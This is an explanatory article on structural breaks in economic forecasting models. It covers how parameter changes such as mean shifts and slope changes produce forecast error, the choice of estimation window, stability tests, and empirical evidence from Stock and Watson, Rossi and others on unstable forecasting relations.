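# Structural breaks in forecasting models: how to detect them, and how to forecast after one with little or no new data

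## Forecasting models, parameters and structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in one or more parameters of the process that generates a data series. Econometricians call the date of an abrupt change a break-point, and statisticians call it a change-point. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) uses the terms interchangeably. Breaks matter in forecasting because forecasters fit a model to historical data and then assume that the fitted relation will stay the same, an assumption called structural stability. If the relation changes, the model's estimated parameters still describe the old process.

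Economists have long had reasons to expect such changes. Boldea and Hall point to worries about stability from as early as 1939. They also point to Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people adapt their decisions to government policy, so a new policy can change the behaviour on which a model's parameters depend.

### Predictive regressions and their errors

A common forecasting model is the predictive regression, an equation that relates a future value to variables known today. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, for example, forecast real GDP in nine industrial economies from the slope of the yield curve, which is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. With one predictor the equation is

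$$y_{t+1} = a + b\,x_t + u_{t+1}.$$

Here $y_{t+1}$ could be next quarter's growth and $x_t$ this quarter's interest-rate gap, while $u_{t+1}$ is noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The intercept $a$ and the slope $b$ are the coefficients. Together with $\sigma$, they are the model's parameters, and nobody observes them directly.

Forecasters usually estimate the coefficients by ordinary least squares. The method picks the values $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ that make the sum of squared gaps between actual and fitted outcomes as small as possible, which gives

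$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)(y_{t+1}-\bar y)}{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)^2}, \qquad \hat a = \bar y - \hat b\,\bar x,$$

where bars denote averages over the estimation window, the stretch of past data that the forecaster uses. In a model with no predictor, only an intercept, the least-squares estimate is simply the average of past outcomes.

The forecast origin is the date $T$ when the forecaster makes the forecast, knowing no later outcomes. The forecast is $\hat y_{T+1} = \hat a + \hat b\,x_T$. Suppose $\hat a$ is 1, $\hat b$ is 0.8 and the interest-rate gap $x_T$ is 1.5 points. The forecast is then growth of 2.2 percent. If growth turns out to be 1.7 percent, the forecast error, which is the outcome minus the forecast, is −0.5 points.

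A single forecast error is weak evidence about a model, so forecasters average many. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) describes the standard routine, out-of-sample evaluation. The forecaster estimates the model on data up to some date, forecasts the outcome $h$ periods later (the forecast horizon), records the error, and repeats this from later dates. The average of the squared errors is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE. Squaring makes one error of 4 count as much as sixteen errors of 1.

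The expected squared error at a given origin has a useful decomposition. Let $f$ be the prediction $a + b\,x_T$ computed with the true coefficients, those in force at $T+1$. The forecast error is then $u_{T+1} + (f-\hat y_{T+1})$. The noise at $T+1$ is independent of the data behind the forecast, so the cross term averages to zero and

$$\text{MSFE} = \sigma^2 + \big(f - E[\hat y_{T+1}]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat y_{T+1}).$$

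No estimation method can remove $\sigma^2$. The middle term is the square of the bias, which is the gap between the right prediction and the method's average forecast over many samples. The last term is the variance of those forecasts across samples, and it shrinks as the estimation window grows. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, write the same sum as $\sigma^2(1+B+E)$, with $B$ for squared bias and $E$ for the error from estimating coefficients with limited data. Authors who write only "squared bias plus variance" include the noise in the variance.

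### What can break

Pesaran and Timmermann allow the regression's coefficients and noise variance to change after a date $T_1$. A change in either is a structural break. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, distinguishes a full break, in which every coefficient changes, from a partial break, in which only some do.

A change in the intercept shifts the outcome by the same amount at every value of the predictor, while a change in the slope alters how strongly the outcome responds to the predictor. The Phillips curve, which links inflation to slack in the economy, is a well-known example. Boldea and Hall cite several studies in which it flattened or otherwise changed over time.

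A change in the noise variance can make forecast intervals too wide or too narrow even when it doesn't affect the point forecast. US output growth became much steadier in the mid-1980s, in what economists call the Great Moderation. Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, report that McConnell and Perez-Quiros found that mean growth was constant between 1953 and 1999 but the variance changed in 1984. In an example with US GDP, Hansen estimated an error variance of 14.8 before 1983 and 4.9 after. A forecaster who kept using the earlier estimate would have drawn intervals about 1.7 times as wide as they should have been.

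The long-run mean of a series can depend on more than one coefficient. A first-order autoregression, $y_t = c + \phi\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, regresses a series on its own previous value. With $\phi$ between −1 and 1, the long-run mean is $c/(1-\phi)$. If $c=1$, raising $\phi$ from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the mean from 2 to 4, but if $c=0$, the mean stays at zero. A change in the long-run mean is a location shift, whichever coefficient causes it. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, rank unmodelled location shifts as the most damaging source of systematic forecast failure.

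A model's parameters need not all change at the same time. *Detection of Structural Distortions in Functional Time Series* (2026) presents a model for series in which each observation is a whole curve. In this model, the mean level, the noise variance and the dynamics can each change at their own date or stay constant.

### Drift, regimes and outliers

An abrupt break is one of several ways a series can depart from its past. Pesaran and colleagues contrast it with continuous drift, which they model as a random walk in which each period's coefficient equals the previous one plus a small random step. Abrupt breaks are few and may be large relative to the noise. Under drift, last quarter's coefficient is still nearly right, so recent data are always of some use, but after an abrupt break even yesterday's data may come from the old process.

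Parameters may also switch back and forth among a few sets of values. Forecasters usually represent this with a Markov-switching model, in which an unobserved state, such as expansion or recession, determines the parameters, and the probability of moving to another state depends only on the current one. When a state returns, data from its earlier occurrences become relevant again. But regime-switching models, as Castle and colleagues note, rely on regularities in past shifts. They are therefore of little use when the parameters move to values they have not taken before.

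An outlier involves no lasting change in parameters. Lin and Eck (2020), in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*, model a temporary shock by adding to an autoregression a term that equals $\alpha$ in a single period and zero in every other. The series may still take time to settle, because each value depends on the one before. With $\phi=0.5$, a shock of 8 adds 4 in the following period and 2 in the period after that. The intercept, slope and noise variance stay the same throughout. A single strange observation could be an outlier, the start of a new regime or the first observation after a break, and it is often impossible to tell which without later data.

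### A series whose mean shifts

The simplest case with a break has no predictor at all. A series fluctuates around a mean $\mu$ with noise standard deviation $\sigma$, and after $n$ observations the mean moves by $\delta$ and stays there:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \mu + \sigma\varepsilon_t & t = 1,\dots,n \\ \mu + \delta + \sigma\varepsilon_t & t > n \end{cases}$$

The $\varepsilon_t$ are independent, with mean zero and variance one. At time $T = n+m$, the forecaster has $m$ post-break observations and wants to predict $y_{T+1}$. The right prediction is $\mu+\delta$.

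One option is to ignore the break and average all $n+m$ observations. A fraction $n/(n+m)$ of them have the old mean, so the forecast falls short of the right prediction by $\delta n/(n+m)$ on average. The other option is to average only the $m$ observations after the break, which removes the bias and raises the variance. The formulas that Pesaran and colleagues derive for this model give

$$\text{MSFE}_{\text{all}} = \sigma^2 + \delta^2\Big(\frac{n}{n+m}\Big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}, \qquad \text{MSFE}_{\text{post}} = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

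For $n = 95$, and in units of $\sigma^2$, so that 1.00 is the best that anyone could do:

| Post-break observations ($m$) | All data, $\delta=\sigma/2$ | All data, $\delta=\sigma$ | Post-break data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.91 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1.26 | 2.01 | no estimate |

With many post-break observations the problem is mild. The forecaster who knows the break date can discard the old data and lose almost nothing.

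With only a few post-break observations, the benefit of dropping the old data depends on the size of the shift. With $m=5$ post-break observations, dropping the old data cuts the MSFE by 37 percent if the mean has moved by a full standard deviation, but by only 3 percent if it has moved by half of one. With $m=1$ and the smaller shift, discarding the old data produces far worse forecasts than ignoring the break. Small $m$ is also normal. According to *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, the post-break sample is typically much smaller than the combined sample, however long the full record.

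How many observations count as "a few" also depends on the method. *SynForecast* (2026) reports a controlled test on panels of 300 simulated monthly series, each 144 observations long, in two versions that are identical until one has a level shift of three times the series' median standard deviation. A seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last observed year, lost accuracy only when the break fell within that year. An exponential-smoothing model that used the whole history lost little accuracy from breaks six or more observations back. NHITS, a neural network with only the last 18 observations as input, lost a lot of accuracy from breaks within those observations and almost none from older ones. The shift in this test was large, which makes quick adaptation look easier than it would be after a smaller one. In the mean-shift model, the average of six observations has a standard error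 of about $0.41\sigma$, so a shift of $\sigma/2$ would be hard to distinguish from noise.

When there are no post-break observations ($m=0$), every outcome in the record comes from the process with mean $\mu$. The probability of that record is the same whether $\delta$ is $+3\sigma$, $-3\sigma$ or zero, so the target's own history cannot be used to estimate $\delta$. Nor can past accuracy be used to detect the break, because an out-of-sample evaluation on the old data would show an MSFE close to $\sigma^2$, while the true MSFE for the next forecast is about $\sigma^2+\delta^2$. Much of the literature on estimation after breaks starts once some post-break data are available. Pesaran and Timmermann state that they assume no break in the period being forecast; otherwise, they write, the best forecast would have to consider the distribution from which the new parameters come.

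### When the shock is known and its effect is not

A forecaster can have information about a break before there is any post-break data. For example, a company may announce terrible news an hour after the stock exchange closes. An analyst forecasting tomorrow's price knows what happened and when, and can be fairly sure that it matters, but the price series ends before the announcement. In the notation of the mean-shift example, the analyst knows $n$, has good reason to think that $\delta$ is not zero, and has $m=0$.

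The situation is common because events and measurements often happen at different times. Lundquist and Eck (2024), in *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information*, point out that financial assets trade heavily in market hours and thinly or not at all outside them, while market-moving news can arrive at any time. Lin and Eck give the example of a firm that has just had a brand crisis and must set production using sales figures only from the good months before it.

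The usual tools for structural breaks fit this case badly. Lundquist and Eck argue that regime-change models are of little use because the date of the change does not need to be estimated and there are no data after it to fit. Wang and Eck (2026), in *postshock*, describe this case as a different information problem from the one that most of the literature on structural change addresses. For instance, a typical intercept correction adds an amount to the model's forecast to offset an error already observed in the target series, but here no such error exists yet. The analyst has a baseline forecast from the model estimated on pre-break data but lacks the shock effect, which is the amount by which the shock will move the outcome away from that baseline.

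In the mean-shift example, a forecaster looking one step ahead needs the size of the first move, whether the shock is a lasting break or a one-period disturbance of the kind that Lin and Eck model. The forecast two steps ahead needs an adjustment of $\delta$ only if the break is lasting, and the forecaster has to judge whether it is before seeing any outcomes.

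## How a break turns into forecast error

How much a break harms a forecast depends on which parameters change and sometimes on the value of the series at the time. Before any post-break data exist, a forecaster cannot measure the harm, but can work out which changes would cause large errors and which would have little effect.

### Sources of forecast error

In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) divide forecast error into seven sources. They separate a model's deterministic terms, such as intercepts and trends, from its stochastic terms, which involve random variables. A slope belongs to the stochastic part because it multiplies a predictor or a past value of the series.

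| Source of error | Example | Effect on the average error |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic change after the forecast origin | The long-run mean rises | Bias |
| Stochastic change after the forecast origin | The slope of an autoregression changes | Bias in some cases, none if the series has mean zero |
| Wrong deterministic terms in the fitted model | The forecaster missed an earlier location shift | Bias |
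| Wrong stochastic terms in the fitted model | The model has one lag and the process has two | None if the series has mean zero |
| Measurement error | The first estimate of last quarter's GDP is too low | Bias in some cases |
| Estimation error | The sample is short | Usually little, mainly more variance |
| Noise | A new shock arrives | None |

The list does not depend on any particular model. It is mainly useful for separating errors that average out from errors that do not. Estimation error and noise make forecasts less precise, but their errors tend to cancel over time, while a location shift produces errors of the same sign period after period. Hendry (2000), in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy*, likewise names deterministic shifts as a major cause of systematic forecast failure and finds that other sources seem to pose fewer problems.

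"Forecast failure" here means forecasts that are significantly less accurate than expected from the model's past fit or earlier forecast record, as defined in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008). A volatile series can have poor forecasts without any failure in this sense.

Under this definition, a badly specified model need not fail. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and omitting a variable adds another 1 to the error variance. The model's past errors already include this extra variance, so the forecaster expects an MSFE of 2 and gets 2. Imprecise estimates and unnecessary variables also lower accuracy without making it much worse than expected. These flaws cause failure mainly when something also changes, such as the mean of the omitted variable.

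### Intercept and slope changes in an autoregression

Take the autoregression $y_t = c + \phi\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ with an intercept of 1, a slope of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1. Its long-run mean is 2. To leave out estimation error, suppose the forecaster knows these values exactly and keeps using them after a break.

If the intercept rises from 1 to 2, the next outcome is $2 + 0.5\,y_T$ plus noise, but the forecast is still $1 + 0.5\,y_T$. The $0.5\,y_T$ terms cancel, so the expected error is 1 whatever the value of $y_T$. The expected error is 1 again in the next period, because the long-run mean has moved from 2 to 4 but each forecast is still halfway between the latest value and 2.

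Now suppose instead that the slope rises to 0.8 and the mean stays at 2, which requires the intercept to fall to 0.4. The change is easier to follow in deviations from the mean. The outcome is $2 + 0.8\,(y_T-2)$ plus noise and the forecast is $2 + 0.5\,(y_T-2)$, so the expected error is

$$0.3\,(y_T-2).$$

This is zero if the last value is 2, 0.9 if it is 5 and −0.3 if it is 1. Over many forecast origins, the positive and negative errors cancel.

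If the slope instead rises to 0.8 and the intercept stays at 1, the mean moves from 2 to 5 and the expected error is $0.3\,y_T$. This error starts at 0.6 if the series is at its old mean and grows to 1.5 once the series has settled around its new mean.

| Break | New mean | Expected error if last value is 2 | Expected error if last value is 5 | MSFE of first forecast | MSFE after series settles |
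|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intercept rises to 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Slope rises to 0.8, mean stays at 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Slope rises to 0.8, intercept stays at 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.48 | 3.50 |

The same change in slope adds 0.25 to the eventual MSFE in one case and 2.50 in the other. Most of the difference comes from the shift in the mean.

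In their 2008 article, Clements and Hendry simulated two series, each of which depends on the previous values of both. In one run they changed every intercept and dynamic coefficient by between 30 and 100 error standard deviations but kept the long-run means the same. The plotted series looked almost identical to those from a run with no break. In another run they changed only the means, by three error standard deviations, and the plotted series changed drastically.

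A break that is invisible in a plot can still matter. In the autoregression, the slope change with a constant mean raises the MSFE by 12 to 25 percent, and a forecast that starts from a value of 5 will be off by 0.9 on average. Clements and Hendry add that a policymaker who relies on an outdated slope could misjudge a policy's effect even if the forecasts look fine.

The most harmful breaks are also the easiest to detect afterwards. In the example with the higher intercept, each error is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the average of nine post-break errors should lie about three standard errors from zero.

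UK money demand in the 1980s is a real example of a shift in the mean. In 1984, British banks began to pay interest on retail checking accounts, so households and firms had less reason to keep their money elsewhere. Clements and Hendry estimated a four-variable model of real M1, a measure of money that includes these accounts, on data from 1964 to mid-1985, and forecast the following four years. Their money equation had been stable for almost a decade and fitted well. Yet one quarter ahead, it systematically forecast falls in real M1 during the fastest rise on record, and almost all the outcomes lay outside the 95 percent forecast intervals.

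The model failed because it omitted the interest rate on M1 itself, which had been zero until the reform. Its forecasts kept returning to the old relation between money, income, inflation and interest rates. Clements and Hendry point out that whether the model breaks down depends on whether the forecaster modifies the interest-rate variable to reflect the reform. Whether there is a structural break therefore depends partly on the model. If this one had included the new interest rate, its coefficients might not have needed to change.

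No method can avoid the first large error after an unanticipated location shift, but corrections based on that error can improve later forecasts. In the M1 case, a forecaster could have learned of the change from the legislation, but the old data contained no direct evidence of how strongly people would respond to interest on checking accounts.

### Slope changes and the forecast origin

An earlier break can also cause forecast errors if the series is still moving towards its new mean. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, extend the decomposition of forecast errors to such breaks. They call a shift in the mean "direct" if a change in the intercept causes it and "induced" if a change in the slope does.

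They find that a slope change causes no systematic error, on average over many forecast origins, if the mean stays constant. At any one origin, the distance between the last value and the mean still affects the error, as in the example with a last value of 5. When the slope change also moves the mean, that distance is no longer random, because just after the break the series is near its old mean and therefore far from its new one.

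For a forecast one period ahead, with $m$ post-break observations, their expression for the expected error becomes

$$E[\text{error}] \approx (1-\phi_p)(\mu^*-\mu_p) - (\phi^*)^m(\phi^*-\phi_p)(\mu^*-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the old mean, $\mu^*$ and $\phi^*$ are the new mean and slope, and $\mu_p$ and $\phi_p$ are the average values of the forecaster's estimates. The part before the minus sign comes from the gap between the new mean and the estimated mean. The part after it reflects how far the series still is from its new mean, and it shrinks as $m$ grows.

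In the example where the slope rises to 0.8 and the intercept stays at 1, a forecaster using the old coefficients has an expected error of $1.5 - 0.9\,(0.8)^m$ after $m$ post-break observations. The expected error is 0.60 with no post-break observations, 0.78 with one and 0.92 with two. It approaches 1.5 as $m$ grows, so the first expected error is 40 percent of the long-run value.

The Oxford researchers began this work because of a puzzle in UK GDP. They fitted a first-order autoregression to monthly log GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the first pandemic lockdowns, and forecast each month from January 2021 to June 2022. The model fitted the past very poorly but forecast well. They then added terms for four level shifts and three one-month disturbances in 2020. The new model fitted the past closely, with a residual standard deviation of about 0.2 percent, but forecast very poorly.

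Their analysis may explain why the simple model succeeded. When a model omits a shift in the mean, least squares tends to push the estimated slope towards one, because a high slope lets the fitted values follow the series to its new level. An error in the estimated mean enters the one-month forecast multiplied by one minus the slope. The estimated slope was about 0.80, so only about a fifth of that error reached the forecast.

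The poor forecasts from the more detailed model were harder to explain. Castle and colleagues suspected that the lockdowns had changed the slope, which the added terms did not allow for, but their method for modelling slope changes did not correct the GDP forecasts. They then dropped the level shifts, kept only one-month effects for the start of the pandemic, and concluded that changed dynamics were not the cause. The UK GDP case that prompted the theory is therefore not an example of it.

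Their simulations give clearer evidence that the type of break matters. Each simulated series had 45 observations and two breaks, the second of which reversed the first. The table shows the square root of the MSFE for forecasts one period ahead, with a noise standard deviation of 1.

| Model | Slope falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and returns | Intercept falls from 5 to 0 and returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores breaks | 2.45 | 2.16 |
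| Allows level shifts only | 3.45 | 1.10 |
| Allows level shifts and slope changes | 1.53 | 1.33 |

Treating the slope change as a level shift produced worse forecasts than ignoring it. Allowing for changes in both slope and intercept was safer, though it made forecasts slightly worse when only the intercept had changed.

Results on real data were mixed. In a model of UK unemployment estimated on data from 1862 to 2009, replacing a level shift in 1974 with a slope change cut the root MSFE from 0.65 to 0.40 percentage points. In a model of UK wage growth over the same years, allowing for slope changes cut the root MSFE from 3.36 to 2.59, but ignoring the breaks gave a still lower 1.89. Each comparison rests on a single short run of forecasts after 2009, so both are weak evidence of how often such modelling helps.

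### Parameter breaks and unstable forecast performance

So far, the noise variance has stayed constant, so any increase in the MSFE came from a change in the coefficients. Rossi calls a forecast unstable when its expected squared error changes over time. She argues that, in general, breaks in the coefficients that interest the researcher are neither necessary nor sufficient for this instability.

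Her simplest examples use a target that depends on one predictor,

$$y_{t+1} = \beta_{t+1}\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $x_t$ and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ are independent, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The forecaster believes that the target is unpredictable and always forecasts zero. The forecast error is then the outcome itself, and

$$\text{MSFE} = \beta^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2.$$

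A break in the coefficient doesn't always make forecast performance unstable, because another change may offset it. Suppose the predictor's variance is always 1 and the forecast always uses $\beta = 0$. At first the true $\beta$ is 0 and the noise variance is 5, so the MSFE is 5. Then $\beta$ rises to 2 and the noise variance falls to 1, so the MSFE is $4 + 1$, which is still 5.

The MSFE can rise even when the coefficient doesn't break. If $\beta$ and the noise variance both stay at 1 but the variance of the predictor rises from 1 to 4, the MSFE of a forecaster who ignores $x$ rises from 2 to 5. The regression of $y$ on $x$ is unchanged, but omitting $x$ produces larger errors because $x$ varies more.

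An exact offset must be rare, but a partial one can easily hide a problem. In Hansen's example with US GDP, the error variance fell from 14.8 to 4.9 in the 1980s. If forecasts had become biased by three percentage points at the same time, the squared bias would have added 9 to the MSFE, which would still have fallen slightly.

Rossi's argument concerns only the coefficients of interest. In each of her examples, either the noise variance or the predictor's variance changes. If the joint behaviour of the target and the predictors stayed the same, a fixed forecasting rule would have constant expected accuracy.

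### Testing parameters or evaluating forecasts

Rossi concludes from these examples that people interested in forecast performance should evaluate the forecasts themselves, using methods that allow accuracy to change over time, instead of testing for breaks in the parameters.

The advice works well when only the predictor's variance changes. A test of $\beta$ would correctly find no break, and a forecaster who relied on that test would miss the rise in MSFE from 2 to 5.

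Tracking the MSFE works less well when a change in noise offsets the change in $\beta$. The MSFE stays at 5, so the forecaster sees no reason to revise the model. But the target has become largely predictable, and a forecast of $2x_t$ would now have an MSFE of 1, which is 80 percent lower.

A broader evaluation would catch this. Rossi also requires that nothing known at the forecast origin predict the forecast error. If the forecaster regressed recent errors on $x$, the estimated slope would be close to 2. But because the forecast is always zero, the errors equal the outcomes, so this regression estimates $\beta$, and a thorough evaluation of the forecasts here amounts to a test of the parameter.

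Diebold (2015), who helped create the Diebold-Mariano test for comparing the accuracy of two sets of forecasts, stresses in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that the test was never meant for comparing models. He argues that simpler and more compelling procedures for comparing models use the full sample. Rossi, summarising his position, acknowledges that in-sample tests may be better for examining a specific feature, such as instability in the parameters. Out-of-sample tests can have less power, meaning a lower chance of detecting a change that has occurred.

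The autoregression shows roughly how large the loss can be. With the slope change from 0.5 to 0.8, a constant mean, and 50 observations on each side of a known break date, the two estimated slopes differ by about 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.15. A test of that difference at the 5 percent level has roughly an even chance of detecting the break. The old model's MSFE rises by 0.25, but the standard error of that rise is about 0.4, so a test based on squared errors would detect the change only about one time in ten.

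In *Comment*, a response to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) accept that out-of-sample tests are weak tools for learning about parameters. But they defend using these tests to judge forecast accuracy, especially when models are unstable, because the sequence of forecasts can show when a method worked and when it failed.

Hansen and Timmermann see out-of-sample tests as a partial safeguard against data mining, the practice of trying many models and reporting the best. In their simulations, the target was pure noise and the researcher searched over regressions with a fixed number of predictors. With 25 candidate predictors, the best regression beat the no-predictor benchmark in-sample at the nominal 5 percent level more than 70 percent of the time. Out of sample, regressions with four predictors reached a 5 percent success rate only when the researcher could choose from 20 candidates,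 which allows 4,845 models. The protection is limited because a researcher who also tries different dates for splitting the sample can more than quadruple the rate of false positives. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results.

Forecasters need each kind of test for a different decision. They should examine a model's forecast errors to decide whether to keep relying on its forecasts, since these can be inaccurate even when a coefficient is constant. They need to know which parameters changed, and when, to decide how to repair the model or which old data to keep. Economists also need the parameters to understand a policy's effects. Clements and Hendry note that a model can forecast badly after a location shift even though its policy implications remain correct.

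Forecasts are also hard to evaluate soon after a break. According to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), splitting the record into subsamples can show how performance changes over time, but the tests can be biased when there are relatively few out-of-sample observations.

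## How often forecasting relations change, and what the Rossi reviews conclude

In the early 1990s, economists had little systematic evidence on how often forecasting relations change. Those who checked a model for stability often just re-estimated it on one part of the sample. In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1994) ran a battery of stability tests on 76 monthly US series from January 1959 to December 1993, including output, employment, prices, interest rates and money. They used each series to forecast every other one, which gave 5,700 pairs. Each equation related the target to six of its own past values and six of the predictor's.

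### Stability tests on US macroeconomic data

A test at the 10 percent level wrongly rejects stability for about one in ten stable relations. Most of the tests rejected stability far more often than that, but the rate depended on the kind of change each test is designed to detect.

| Test | Change it looks for | Share of the 5,700 pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nyblom | Coefficients that drift like a random walk | Over 70% |
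| Nyblom, adjusted for uneven noise variance | The same | Almost 60% |
| Quandt likelihood ratio | One abrupt break at an unknown date | About 60% |
| CUSUM | Errors that pile up in one direction | Low |

Some of these rejections must be false alarms. If a test detects every unstable relation and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the stable ones, a rejection rate of 60 percent implies that $(0.60-0.10)/(1-0.10)$, or 56 percent, of the relations are unstable. The true share is higher if the test misses some unstable relations. The tests also rely on large-sample approximations, but Stock and Watson think these could account for only a small fraction of the rejections. A bigger limitation is that the 5,700 pairs all draw on the same 76 series, so they are far from independent.

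Part of the instability comes from the target rather than from its link with the predictor. For five of the seven price series, the Quandt test rejected stability in all 75 equations that forecast that series. When the same series served as predictors, the test rejected stability in at least a little over half of the equations. The test covers every coefficient, including those on the target's own past values, so it can reject stability even if the predictor's effect has not changed.

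Stock and Watson converted most series to growth rates or monthly changes, which turns a one-time jump in a series' level into a single outlier. This may partly explain why their low CUSUM rates seem to conflict with Clements and Hendry's emphasis on shifts in the mean. Stock and Watson could still have detected a lasting change in average growth, but they found few signs of one.

They then asked whether forecasters could have exploited the instability. They estimated sixteen models per pair on data up to 1978 and forecast each of the next 180 months one month ahead. They kept the coefficients fixed in some models, re-estimated them every month in others, using either all past data or only the last 10 or 20 years, and let them drift in the rest.

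In 57 percent of the pairs, the most accurate model either had fixed coefficients or used all past data. A two-variable model with drifting coefficients was the most accurate in only 10 percent. Choosing the best model with hindsight would have improved forecasts little, because in half of the pairs the two-variable model re-estimated on all past data had an MSFE within 1.4 percent of the best.

Tests can frequently reject the hypothesis that a relation is stable even when adapting to change improves forecasts only slightly. With up to 420 months of data, a test can detect changes too small to matter much for forecasts, and a model that adapts quickly has noisier estimates. Still, in a small fraction of pairs the fixed-coefficient models did very badly while the re-estimated ones did well, so regular re-estimation gave some protection against such failures. The abstract of the journal version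 published two years later, *Evidence on structural instability in macroeconomic time series relations* (1996), is more cautious, referring to substantial instability in "a significant fraction" of the models where the working paper has "widespread instability".

### Predictors that stop working

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, examined whether predictors that have worked go on working. They used quarterly data from seven developed economies between 1959 and 1999 to forecast inflation and output growth four quarters ahead from one predictor at a time. They compared these forecasts with those of an autoregression, separately for 1971–84 and 1985–99.

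Most of their predictors were asset prices, which they define broadly to include interest rates, stock prices, exchange rates and gold prices. The table covers 422 combinations of asset price, country and measure, 211 for inflation and 211 for output.

| Accuracy relative to the autoregression | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Better in both periods | 6% | 10% |
| Better in 1971–84 only | 18% | 21% |
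| Better in 1985–99 only | 29% | 16% |
| Worse in both periods | 46% | 53% |

A good record in 1971–84 was almost no help in choosing a predictor for 1985–99. Of the inflation forecasts that beat the autoregression in the first period, about 24 percent beat it again in the second, compared with 36 percent of all the inflation forecasts. For output, 32 percent of the forecasts that beat it in the first period did so again, compared with 26 percent of all the output forecasts. Stock and Watson conclude that statistical significance within the sample also contained "little or no information" about whether a predictor had been reliable.

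The slope of the US yield curve, also called the term spread, is the best-known case of a changing forecasting relation. Forecasts of US output growth based on it had an MSFE 0.48 times that of the autoregression in 1971–84 and 2.5 times in 1985–99.

The term-spread model's accuracy barely changed, but it lost its advantage because the autoregression improved. Between the two periods, the autoregression's root MSFE fell from 3.19 to 1.31 percentage points as the economy became steadier. The ratios imply that the term-spread model's root MSFE went from about 2.2 to 2.1, so it gained almost nothing from the calmer economy.

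Luck might explain why the predictors' performance changed over time. Stock and Watson tested versions of the models with a fixed number of lags and found that most of the improvements over the autoregression were statistically significant. However, they tested each predictor separately, which does not account for a search through hundreds of candidates.

Other researchers have found that the best predictor changes. Giacomini and Rossi cite work by Ng and Wright, who found that the term spread predicted US output growth well in the early 1980s and then lost its power. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, became more useful, especially in the 2007–09 crisis. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure under a Continuous Record Asymptotic* (2018) describes the predictive ability of both spreads as unstable and episodic.

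### Central banks and professional forecasters

Forecasters who use judgement as well as models have had similar trouble. In the 2021 survey, Rossi plots US forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a panel that the Philadelphia Fed runs. Both forecasters' three-quarter-ahead growth forecasts were roughly accurate from 2003 to 2007, but badly underestimated the fall in output in the 2007–09 recession. The panel made larger errors during the crisis, while the Federal Reserve overestimated the recovery by more.

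Ng and Wright found that the indicators that could have helped were different from the ones that work in normal times. A forecaster who chose predictors by their record up to 2007 would probably not have chosen them.

Inflation forecasts have been wrong in the same direction for years at a time. In the 1970s, when oil prices rose unexpectedly, both the Federal Reserve and the panel forecast too little inflation two quarters ahead. After 1980, they forecast too much for two decades. These errors partly cancel over the whole period, so the average error could look acceptable.

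Giacomini and Rossi report that the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were more accurate than the panel's for most of the 1970s and 1980s. The panel's forecasts caught up in the 1990s and 2000s and were at times more accurate.

### Stock returns and exchange rates

Research on stock returns typically tries to predict the equity premium, which is the return on stocks minus the return on safe government debt. The benchmark is simply its past average. Rossi summarises the main results:

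- Paye and Timmermann (2006) found breaks in the coefficients of regressions that predict stock returns.
- Rapach and Wohar (2006) found that returns were predictable in only a few subsamples.
- Goyal and Welch (2008) found that most models with a good past record, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, had since forecast worse than the historical average.

Rossi extends the comparison with forecasts estimated on the previous twenty years of data. The book-to-market ratio, which compares firms' accounting value with their market value, fitted returns well in the mid-1950s but missed the large falls of the early 2000s. The default yield spread, the gap between yields on lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds, predicted some of the upturns of the mid-1970s but also missed the falls of the early 2000s.

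Uncovered interest parity is a standard theory of exchange rates. If interest rates are two percentage points higher in Britain than in the United States, the theory predicts that the pound will lose about 2 percent against the dollar over a year, which cancels the gain from the higher rate. The usual benchmark for exchange rate forecasts is a random walk, which always predicts no change.

Rossi compares one-month-ahead forecasts of the pound-dollar rate from parity and from a random walk. Parity tracked the large swings somewhat better until the end of 1990, but its performance seemed to worsen afterwards. Because this evidence comes from a plot, Rossi says only that the predictive power "may have disappeared". The pattern agrees with Rossi's separate 2013 survey of exchange-rate models, which found that their predictive ability was short-lived.

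### Flukes and self-defeating forecasts

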